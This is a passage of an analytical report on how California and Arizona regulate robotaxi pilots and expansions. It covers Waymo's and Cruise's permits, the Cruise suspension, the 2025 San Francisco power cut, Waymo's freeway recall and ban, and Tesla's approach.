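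Waymo's simulation of fatal crashes has a similar limit. The company reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but the simulation can't reveal deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample didn't include any.

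A *safety case* combines the different kinds of evidence in one argument. The company lists the hazards, sets a standard for each and explains why its tests show that the car meets those standards. Unlike mileage, this method can cover situations that haven't come up in any pilot, but the company usually writes the argument and chooses the standards. A pilot is most useful here for checking the company's predictions. If the company predicts in its safety case that one trip in 200 will need remote help, and the pilot's 50 cars need it on one trip in 20, officials have found a serious error without waiting for an injury.

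### Does the lack of evidence favour expansion?

The best case for expanding early starts from the same arithmetic. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that nobody may be able to gauge safety accurately until very many driverless cars are on the road. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would cover 275 million miles in about six weeks, while a fleet of 100 would need 12.5 years. If the cars are safer than human drivers, more people also die during the wait. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which early use of cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

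No small pilot could provide proof about deaths, so a city can't reasonably demand it before allowing any expansion. But that proof would be missing whether the cars were safe or dangerous, so its absence can't justify a presumption of approval. The six weeks that would confirm a good fleet's record would produce about 15 deaths if the cars were five times as deadly as human drivers.

Expanding in small steps limits the harm a mistake can do. By the rule of three, a year without a death among the 50 cars doesn't by itself exclude a rate of three deaths a year, though such a rate is very unlikely if the cars have hardly injured anyone. At that rate, 200 cars would kill 12 people a year and 1,000 would kill 60. If officials needed a month to recognise the problem and halt the service, about one person would die in that time with 200 cars and about five with 1,000. This protection only works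 if somebody is willing to reverse the step, which is easier if the city has set a numerical stopping rule beforehand.

Expanding in small steps can also delay safety benefits. If Waymo's figures hold and each robotaxi mile replaces a human one, its cars prevent about three injury crashes per million miles. Holding such a fleet at 200 cars for a year instead of 1,000 would then mean 40 million fewer robotaxi miles and around 120 more injury crashes. A company with that record has a good case for expanding in larger steps in places like those where it already drives. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies, and a newcomer with 2.5 million miles has no comparable case.

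Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies followed by scheduled safety reviews, with requirements that change as the evidence comes in. This approach needs information that most companies don't provide. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said that current data collection wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. If another company grew from 50 cars to 1,000, the city would see more crashes but couldn't tell whether the cars had become more dangerous or had only driven further.

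## Do California's permit stages hold companies back?

In California, a company needs permission from two state agencies before it can charge for rides in a driverless car. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car can use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousine and charter companies, decides whether the company can carry passengers and charge them. Cities can't veto either decision. The DMV calls its rules the most comprehensive in the country, so if permit stages hold companies back anywhere in the United States, they should do so in California.

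### The road permits

The California DMV issues three permits: for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment. Until 2026, a company could move from one permit to the next without driving a set distance. The older rule on driverless testing, the California Code of Regulations' *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver*, had no mileage minimum. For deployment, the manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its cars and was "satisfied" that they were safe, as the California DMV (2021) explained when it gave deployment permits to Waymo and to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

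The final rules of 28 April 2026 require more of companies. A company must now complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, first with a safety driver and then without, and write a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. It must also report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. The California DMV can use the mileage to calculate how often these events happen.

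The 50,000-mile minimum probably won't stop a serious company. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), and the minimum is about half a per cent of that. The safety case matters more, because officials can reject it. Under a December 2025 draft of the rules, the DMV could ask outside experts to review a company's safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

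The DMV can refuse a deployment permit if it isn't satisfied that the cars avoid "unreasonable risk". But its announcement of the new rules gives no crash or failure rate that would block the next stage. A company with a poor record therefore can't tell in advance whether it will be refused, and it's hard for outsiders to judge how strict the officials were.

California has been much tougher on heavy trucks. Before April, companies couldn't test or deploy any self-driving vehicle over 10,000 pounds there, while driverless trucking advanced in Texas (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Truck companies must now log 500,000 miles in each phase. At least 100,000 must be driven in California, but the rest can come from other states (Cannon, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, 2026). The old ban clearly held these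 companies back, but it did so by prohibiting pilots altogether, so they couldn't get past it by showing good results in California.

### The passenger permits

The CPUC has its own ladder, and a company needs the matching DMV permit for each step:

| CPUC permit | Can the company charge? | Main requirements | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a driver | No | DMV testing permit | Staff |
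| Driverless pilot | No | DMV driverless testing permit, passenger safety plan | Staff |
| Deployment with a driver | Yes | DMV deployment permit | Staff |
| Driverless deployment | Yes | DMV deployment permit, insurance, passenger safety plan | Commissioners, by vote |
| New area for driverless deployment | Yes | DMV approval of the area, revised passenger safety plan | Staff |

New entrants must also attest to 30 days of driving on California roads. In the passenger safety plan, the company describes how it will help riders find the right car, answer their calls, deal with hostile people and serve passengers with disabilities. Staff check that the plan covers every required topic. In describing these requirements, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) mentions no result that a company must achieve in the pilot before it can start charging passengers.

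The pilot could hardly have shaped the deployment rules, because the CPUC adopted them in November 2020, seven months before it issued its first driverless pilot permit, to Cruise. San Francisco's two transport agencies, SFMTA and SFCTA, asked for a rehearing in *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, and the CPUC modified its decision in 2021 but kept the permits. It had also promised a later rulemaking to study the companies' data and revise the rules. It announced that proceeding in August 2025, when Waymo was already approved for San Francisco, Los Angeles and San José (CPUC, 2025).

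### The votes of August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Until then Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city, and Waymo's driverless rides were free. The commissioners had postponed the decision twice that summer.

In its legal challenge to Waymo's approval, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, argued that driverless cars had impeded firefighters and other first responders more than 50 times by 7 August. Cars had driven over fire hoses and into active emergency scenes. Others had blocked public transport by stopping unexpectedly in unsafe places.

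A small fleet can provide this kind of evidence. The 50 incidents were enough to show that the problem was real, but not to calculate a failure rate, which also requires a count of the emergencies that the cars passed without trouble. The city's total also covered driverless cars in general, though each company had its own application. The incidents were still enough to justify asking the companies for the missing numbers.

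The majority relied mainly on the 2020 decision. The companies had submitted what that decision required, and the DMV, which was responsible for road safety, had approved their cars. The CPUC treated the city's objections as policy arguments that didn't belong in a decision on one company's application. John Reynolds, a commissioner who had worked as a lawyer for Cruise, acknowledged that the CPUC didn't yet have the data to judge the cars against human drivers, but he voted yes because he believed the technology could make roads safer.

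Genevieve Shiroma voted against letting the companies expand because she first wanted a better explanation of why the cars were getting in the way of first responders. She had been the commissioner in charge of the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020), so she knew as well as anyone the requirements that the majority was applying.

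The majority had a reasonable case. Companies can't easily plan if a regulator adds new requirements after they have met the published ones, and no small fleet could have proved that it caused fewer deaths than human drivers. But neither point explains why the commissioners attached no conditions. They could have capped the fleets for six months or made the companies report every time their cars blocked a fire engine. SFMTA complained that the CPUC didn't even require Waymo to track such incidents.

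The CPUC adopted new data-reporting requirements in November 2024, 15 months after the vote and more than a year after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. The legal challenge did not overturn Waymo's approval.

The votes were a weak gate by the four questions for judging a pilot. The CPUC had fixed a criterion beforehand, but it was a list of documents. The city had collected relevant results, and the commissioners had the formal power to refuse. The results may have helped to delay the vote, but they didn't narrow the permits the companies received.

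### Waymo's new areas

After 2023, Waymo no longer needed a vote for each expansion. Once the DMV had approved a larger operational design domain, CPUC staff reviewed the revised safety plan:

| Area | Filed with the CPUC | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
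| San José and more of the Peninsula | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

In June 2024, the commissioners upheld the staff's approval of the Los Angeles expansion, which opponents had asked them to review. The latest approval is by far the largest. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that it covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. It also covers a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo said it would open these areas gradually, so for now its own plans limit its growth more than the permit does.

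The DMV, which is responsible for road safety, approved Waymo's larger area on 21 November 2025, 29 days before a power cut in San Francisco during which the company's cars jammed major intersections. In February, while the CPUC was still considering the expansion, San Diego's public transport agency, the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), cited the power cut in a protest to the CPUC, warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks. CPUC staff replied that a car's ability to drive safely was a matter for the DMV. They also ruled that arguments about local control and harm to taxi drivers were outside the scope of the application.

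The power cut may still have slowed the approval. In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protected riders during major disruptions and how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars. Waymo described its incident teams and age checks two weeks later, and staff approved the expansion in August without reducing the area. Staff wrote that they wanted to develop the record on these subjects. That doesn't prove the power cut prompted the question about disruptions, but the question is the best evidence in these four cases that trouble in an existing service affected the next expansion.

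The DMV could have narrowed its own approval under its new rules, but the burden of proof would then have been on its officials.

### The rules now under revision

The CPUC's current rulemaking would leave more decisions to staff. In the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, Commissioner Matthew Baker rejected a new 30-day driving requirement for companies that enter new areas. Los Angeles's transport department had asked for one when a company added a new type of road, such as freeways. Baker agreed with Waymo that the requirement was meant to give new entrants road experience, which existing operators already have.

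That reasoning works for a company adding another district of similar streets, but it is much weaker for freeways. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways two months after Baker's proposal.

The proposal would also let staff restore a company's CPUC permit after a suspension, once the DMV had restored its own permit and the company had shown that the problem was resolved. San Francisco's transport agency wanted commissioners to decide most of these cases. Under the proposal, staff could still refer disputed cases to them. Baker also proposed letting companies in the driverless pilot serve airports that agree to it, and requiring those companies to publish where and when their cars can drive.

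The CPUC seems to have adopted the airport change. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), a machine-written article on the Chinese news site Sina, reports that the CPUC relaxed its airport rules in December. The article's description of the new procedure is looser than Baker's draft, so the final wording may differ from the draft.

### Why so few companies reach the top

Fewer companies hold each successive permit. In March 2025, 30 companies could test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*. About six could test without one, and three (Mercedes-Benz, Nuro and Waymo) had deployment permits. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, an undated list that may omit newer permits, covers passenger service. It shows six companies in the pilot with a driver, two (Waymo and Zoox) with active driverless pilot permits, and only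 Waymo with an active driverless deployment permit.

Most of the drop in these figures from one permit stage to the next has possible causes other than strict permit rules. Nvidia and Qualcomm hold testing permits but mainly sell chips and software to other companies. Mercedes-Benz's deployment permit is for a level 3 system in private cars. Some companies ran out of money or lost their backers. Ghost Autonomy, one of the six companies in the pilot with a driver, closed in 2024, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise that year.

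The first stage has also lost companies, although it is the easiest to enter. In 2018, 60 companies had licences to test nearly 300 cars in California, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo fully driverless car permit california dmv* (2018). The number of companies had halved by 2025. Many companies founded during the boom in self-driving cars failed, which can explain the drop even if the standard for the final stage isn't strict.

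Refusals would be better evidence, but they are hard to find. Between 2022 and August 2026 the CPUC decided at least six requests from Cruise and Waymo to start or expand driverless deployment, and approved them all. If nine in ten applicants deserved approval, a regulator that made no mistakes would still approve six in a row about half the time. The six requests also came from only two companies, both among the best funded in the industry, so they are weak evidence of how the CPUC would treat a weak applicant.

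Delays are more common. Cruise filed its first application for driverless deployment in November 2021, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, and waited until June 2022 for approval. Waymo began testing in California in 2014 and received a deployment permit in 2021. Waymo spent much of that time building a car that worked, and it is hard to say how much time the permits added.

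A permit stage has more clearly held back Zoox, which Amazon owns. Zoox carries passengers in San Francisco in cars without steering wheels, but it can't charge them. Because federal standards assume a human driver, it needed a federal exemption before it could seek state permission to charge. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reported that the exemption came on 30 July 2026, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years. Amazon hopes eventually to build up to 10,000 a year. The rules have cost Zoox fares, but the wait was due to the design of its car. Its pilot had gone well, with half a million riders across San Francisco and Las Vegas by the company's count.

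### Tesla

Tesla is a useful test of whether the permit stages hold companies back, because it wants to run robotaxis widely and behaves differently from state to state. In California, it has a DMV permit to test with a safety driver but isn't on the CPUC's list of self-driving permits. Its Bay Area ride service has a human driver in every car and uses an ordinary charter permit, the kind a limousine company holds, as 洗车日 explains.

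Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee riding in each car, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without one. Curry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* that by July Tesla was also testing its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, on public roads there.

Nevada allowed Tesla to expand much faster. On 20 August 2026, the state's transportation authority approved up to 5,000 driverless cars in the Las Vegas area during the first 12 months of Tesla's permit, according to *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business and Industry, 2026). Waymo, which has a far longer driverless record, got 1,000. A day earlier, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) had reported a limit of 10 cars and 45 mph, which may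 belong to a separate permit. Either way, Tesla was approved for the number it had requested, and the difference between the two companies' limits didn't follow the evidence on safety.

California's rules therefore do change what Tesla does. Tesla runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat in Austin, but pays people to sit there in San Francisco. Differences between the cities' streets might explain some of this, but not why Tesla hasn't taken the next step towards a driverless permit. It reported no autonomous test miles to the DMV for 2020 to 2024. The required distance can't be the obstacle, because a hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in five days.

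Tesla may be avoiding the reports and the safety case that come with testing. If so, California's standard would be keeping out a company that dislikes disclosure, regardless of how good its cars are. Tesla may instead doubt that its system would pass, in which case the standard would be deterring a company that isn't ready, as it should. Tesla has told the CPUC that its operational design domains contain trade secrets and that it shouldn't have to publish them, which is consistent with a dislike of disclosure but doesn't rule out doubts about the system.

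Neither explanation depends on a pilot having gone badly, since Tesla hasn't run a driverless pilot in California. Tesla can also keep expanding its service there with human drivers. This is level 2 driving, so the miles don't count towards a driverless permit and don't carry the same reporting duties. Tesla can win customers, hire staff and sign airport agreements before it gives the state any driverless results to judge.

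### Supporters, opponents and the cities

By 2026 Waymo's supporters outnumbered its opponents at the CPUC. Its latest expansion drew 29 letters of support and two protests. The supporters included organisations for blind people, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, cycling groups, and chambers of commerce in San Diego and Sacramento, where the company hadn't yet received permission to charge for driverless rides. The protests came from San Diego's MTS, which regulates taxis, and its taxicab committee. Waymo filed more information in May, which drew eight more letters of support and no protests.

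This fits the argument that constituencies form early, though some of these groups have their own reasons for supporting robotaxis. A robotaxi gives a blind person more independence whether or not Waymo has sought support from the local chamber of commerce. Disability groups also haven't always agreed. In 2021 Disability Rights California protested Cruise's first application for driverless deployment, and Cruise (2021) had to answer the protest.

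The letters probably had little direct effect on the decision, because staff could only check whether Waymo's plan met the requirements. They may have more influence on the people who write those requirements. Unions and taxi drivers have focused on the same people. On 29 October 2026, Uber and Lyft drivers, public employees and local officials rallied outside a CPUC meeting to demand more local control, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

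So far the legislature has given cities more power in emergencies than over expansion. SB 915, a 2024 bill by state senator Dave Cortese, would have let cities set their own rules for robotaxis, but it passed the Senate and failed in the Assembly. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks off the roads, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). AB 1777, which became law in 2024, and the new DMV rules allow police to send a company a notice when its driverless car commits a traffic violation, and allow local emergency officials to order robotaxis out of an area.

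A local veto might leave a robotaxi company facing dozens of different rules in one metropolitan area, because its service crosses city boundaries. Waymo made this argument against a veto in its reply to San Diego's protest and pointed out that the CPUC had already rejected one in 2020. But cities also see problems that the state may miss, as San Francisco did with its fire crews. The state could give cities a right to have such evidence considered without giving them a veto.

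Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that San Diego's transport officials renewed their call for local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. The city's emergency officials can now order Waymo's cars away from a fire, and the company must direct the cars to leave within two minutes, but they still can't limit how many cars it brings to San Diego.

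## What has California done when expanded services failed?

California's cities can't limit how many robotaxis a company runs, but the state's DMV can cut back a service after it has grown. It has done this to both companies that won the August 2023 votes. Cruise lost its entire driverless service within 11 weeks of the votes and never got it back. Waymo lost access to freeways in November 2026 but could still operate on city streets. Between those two decisions, a power cut left Waymo's cars stuck across San Francisco, and the company resumed service the next day.

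### Cruise in 2023

On 17 August, a week after the vote, a Cruise car with a passenger inside collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated that crash and another, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco*. San Francisco had been telling the CPUC all summer that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire crews, so officials knew about this kind of problem before they allowed the expansion.

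On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then ran over the same person and stopped on top of them. The car next tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian another 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but the software didn't detect that somebody was under the car.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds:

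- The cars were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
- Something that Cruise or its staff did, or failed to do, made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Public safety required an immediate suspension.

Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and the company had to satisfy the department before it could return.

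The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresentation for failing to disclose that the car had tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian. Cruise told Axios that it had shown officials the full video. According to the DMV's order, the department received that video only on 13 October, after another agency had mentioned the car's second movement. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but hadn't pointed out the dragging.

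In 2024, Cruise faced three penalties over what it had told officials about the crash, not how the car had driven. It agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. It also accepted a $500,000 fine in an agreement with the Justice Department, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. The decision suggests that sunk costs do not reliably keep failing programmes alive. California's suspension surely made the decision easier, since Cruise had lost its main market and more than a year of growth, but General Motors might have stopped anyway.

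### The crash or the missing information?

It's hard to say how much of the suspension was due to the crash and how much to the missing information. Only one of the four grounds is explicitly about misrepresentation, and the DMV could have suspended the permits on the first ground alone. Officials had also acted on crashes in August, when nobody had accused Cruise of hiding anything, but they only halved the fleet. By October a pedestrian had been badly injured and the DMV no longer trusted Cruise, and either could explain why it went from halving the fleet to suspending all of it.

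The dates suggest that the information mattered a good deal. The DMV knew within about a day that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian, but it left the permits in place until 11 days after it received the full video. However, the video also made the crash look worse, because it showed the car moving off with a person underneath. If Cruise had been honest, it might have faced the same suspension a week or two earlier.

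A regulator that relies on a company's own account of its crashes can't properly judge a pilot or an expanded service if that account is incomplete. Suspending a company for concealment therefore protects the evidence for later decisions, even if its cars are no more dangerous than the regulator thought.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that this system worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and resumed it the next day.

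Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. Waymo cautioned that some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports at least 63 retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. The agency's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably counts stops rather than cars.

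SFCTA and Waymo described the effect on emergency services differently. SFCTA says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the CPUC that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. Both accounts could be accurate, since a car can delay an ambulance without anybody moving it.

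On 6 January, the CPUC asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long, why, and what the company had done to prevent a repeat. At a conference three days later, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo claimed the number of stops was confidential but released it on 30 January. At a city hearing in March, the company still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote worker.

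The ratio of remote staff to cars is the figure officials most need for judging the next power cut. Suppose each car in a blackout asks for help once every five minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds. Fifty cars would keep five people busy, while 800 would need 80. A pilot with 50 cars and ten remote staff would get through the blackout easily, but the city would learn nothing about whether the larger fleet could. Anyone who knew the staffing ratio could have foreseen the problem before the blackout.

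Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. It argued that the event raised no safety issue for the CPUC's rulemaking. By contrast, Philip Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. CPUC staff later asked Waymo for much less, only a description of its procedures.

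It's unclear whether the power cut delayed Waymo's expansion. CPUC staff took 198 days to approve the company's 2026 request, far longer than they took for its previous two. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) reports that staff put the request on hold until 27 June, then extended the hold to 25 September. The CPUC notes that staff commonly suspend such requests for further review, so the hold alone is weak evidence that the power cut caused the delay. Insurance Journal's *California Puts Waymo Robotaxi Expansion Application on Hold Until June 19* (2024) reported an earlier four-month hold, which staff ended in less than two weeks.

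The extension is better evidence of a delay, but the power cut may not have caused the delay. Staff waited 93 days before asking about disruptions, and after Waymo answered, they took another 91 days to approve the expansion. During those 91 days, Waymo was also dealing with a problem on the freeways.

### Waymo's freeway pauses

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It started with a select group of riders, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025), so it was piloting freeway rides within a service that had already expanded.

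Five months later, Waymo cars in Phoenix began driving past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's field safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

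On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars, all capable of driving on freeways without a driver. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company can handle itself because it owns the cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that public rides came back gradually from late July.

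This was Waymo's sixth recall, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and came a month after a recall over cars driving into flooded roads. Waymo stressed that it had restricted its freeway service voluntarily and told regulators about the problem. Restricting service voluntarily was quicker than waiting for an order, but it also seems to have let Waymo decide when the cars were ready to return.

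Waymo's cars probably returned to highways too early. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In a widely shared video, an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on every freeway in California. The restriction covers both its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. It told KQED that the latest incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents in May (*‘Hazard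 to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). The failure of those earlier measures therefore seems to have been a major reason for the decision.

The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. City service continued as normal. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

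Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that those on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. In May it had told SFist (2026) that its cars safely got through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. At that rate they would have passed nearly 400,000 zones between 11 April and 18 May, while the recall report lists 13 entries. But the total presumably includes roadworks on quiet city streets, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for freeways. The cars also share software, so if one mishandles a closure, every car that follows may do the same. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May, and a construction crew could face several cars in a night.

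Waymo must show the DMV that it has fixed the problems before it can return. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timeline.

### Had freeway approval required this evidence?

The published rules didn't require evidence on construction zones. The DMV's "unreasonable risk" standard has no separate test for them, and the CPUC doesn't list them among the topics for the passenger safety plan. Waymo may well have given the DMV such evidence privately. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that before the launch, Waymo had tested freeway driving on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and had worked out protocols with the highway patrol.

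Los Angeles wanted a 30-day driving requirement for new types of road, but even that might not have helped, because the first incidents in the recall report came five months after the public launch.

The pace of approval is more troubling. The DMV approved Waymo's larger area on 21 November 2025, nine days after the company announced public freeway rides, so it can't have learned much from those rides. By the following August, the state knew what had happened that spring, including a recall of every Waymo car that could drive on a freeway by itself. CPUC staff still approved Waymo's request that month as submitted, because the CPUC leaves road safety to the DMV. The request covered freeways in 18 counties, according to Electrek, and three months later the DMV banned the cars from all those freeways.

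### How the responses compare

| Failure | Response | Time to response | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crashes, August 2023 | DMV asked for a fleet cut | About a day | Half the fleet | Full suspension in October |
| Cruise dragging, October 2023 | DMV suspended two permits | 22 days | All driverless driving in California | Cruise never regained the permits |
| Waymo power cut, December 2025 | CPUC sent questions | 17 days | No service, beyond Waymo's own overnight halt | Perhaps a slower approval |
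| Waymo construction zones, May 2026 | Waymo restricted itself | One day | Freeway driving | Return from 25 June |
| Waymo construction zones, November 2026 | DMV restricted two permits | Six days | Driverless freeway driving in California | No date for return |

The DMV's six days in November came almost six months after seven cars had driven into a Bay Area construction zone, so its response was slower than it looks. Its response to Cruise was broader and lasted longer, possibly because Cruise had injured somebody and misled officials, whereas Waymo had done neither on the freeways. Another possible reason is that the DMV now has better tools. Its April 2026 rules allow it to restrict where and how a company drives, and officials may be more willing to close one kind of road than to shut down a service many people use.

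The power cut was an exception, because the state left the service running afterwards. It delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, which is arguably worse than anything Waymo's cars did on the freeways. One defence of the state's decision is that Waymo had already restarted and made changes, and that another power cut on that scale might not happen for years, whereas construction crews work on California's freeways every week.

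### Conditional permits or a late check?

In the DMV's favor, it kept its power to refuse companies even after they had invested heavily and won supporters. It shut down Cruise 75 days after the CPUC let the company expand, and it restricted Waymo three months after that company's biggest approval. Companies that expand in California can't treat their permits as permanent, which may make them more careful.

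The argument against relying on suspensions is that they come only after people have been exposed to the danger. The pedestrian in San Francisco and the crews on Highway 101 hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and a suspension couldn't undo what had happened to them.

How much each failure counts against the state depends on whether anyone could have found the fault earlier. The dragging involved a rare sequence of events that a small pilot would probably have missed, so a quick suspension may have been the best check available. The power cut was easier to anticipate, because a city could have asked how many remote staff Waymo had. Roadworks are routine on freeways, so the DMV could and should have required a good record on them before it approved driverless cars there, instead of leaving the problem to a later suspension.

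Waymo's return could still be subject to a real test, because the DMV now has a specific failure to ask about and the company has the burden of proof. A numerical standard would help. By the rule of three, if Waymo's cars met 300 freeway closures without entering any, that would show that the failure rate is below about one in 100. If the full fleet met 100 closures a night, a rate near that limit could still put a car among the construction crews every night. Meeting 3,000 closures without an entry would lower the limit to about one car every ten nights, and Waymo could collect this evidence with its specialists at the wheel.

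## What happened in Arizona, where the state set few stages?

In Arizona, a company can run driverless cars on public roads after filing two documents, without official approval. The state doesn't require test miles, a period with safety drivers, or free rides before paid ones. Waymo went through stages around Phoenix anyway, so comparing its progress there and in San Francisco helps show how much California's permits slowed it down. Uber tested under the same loose rules, and in March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

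### Two documents and no approval

Governor Doug Ducey issued Arizona's first rules as an executive order in August 2015. The order told state agencies to support self-driving cars and created an advisory committee, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The committee met twice. One member later told federal investigators that many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies.

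The Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) used the lack of rules to attract companies. In a December 2016 press release quoted by Voice Media Group, it called Arizona an ideal place to test because there were "no special permits or licensing required".

Ducey's second order, on 1 March 2018, added conditions for cars with nobody inside. A company had to send ADOT a written statement that its cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely if the system failed, and were registered and insured. It could send the statement up to 60 days after it started testing, and ADOT had no process for checking whether it was true. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A company that kept a safety driver in the car didn't have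 to file anything.

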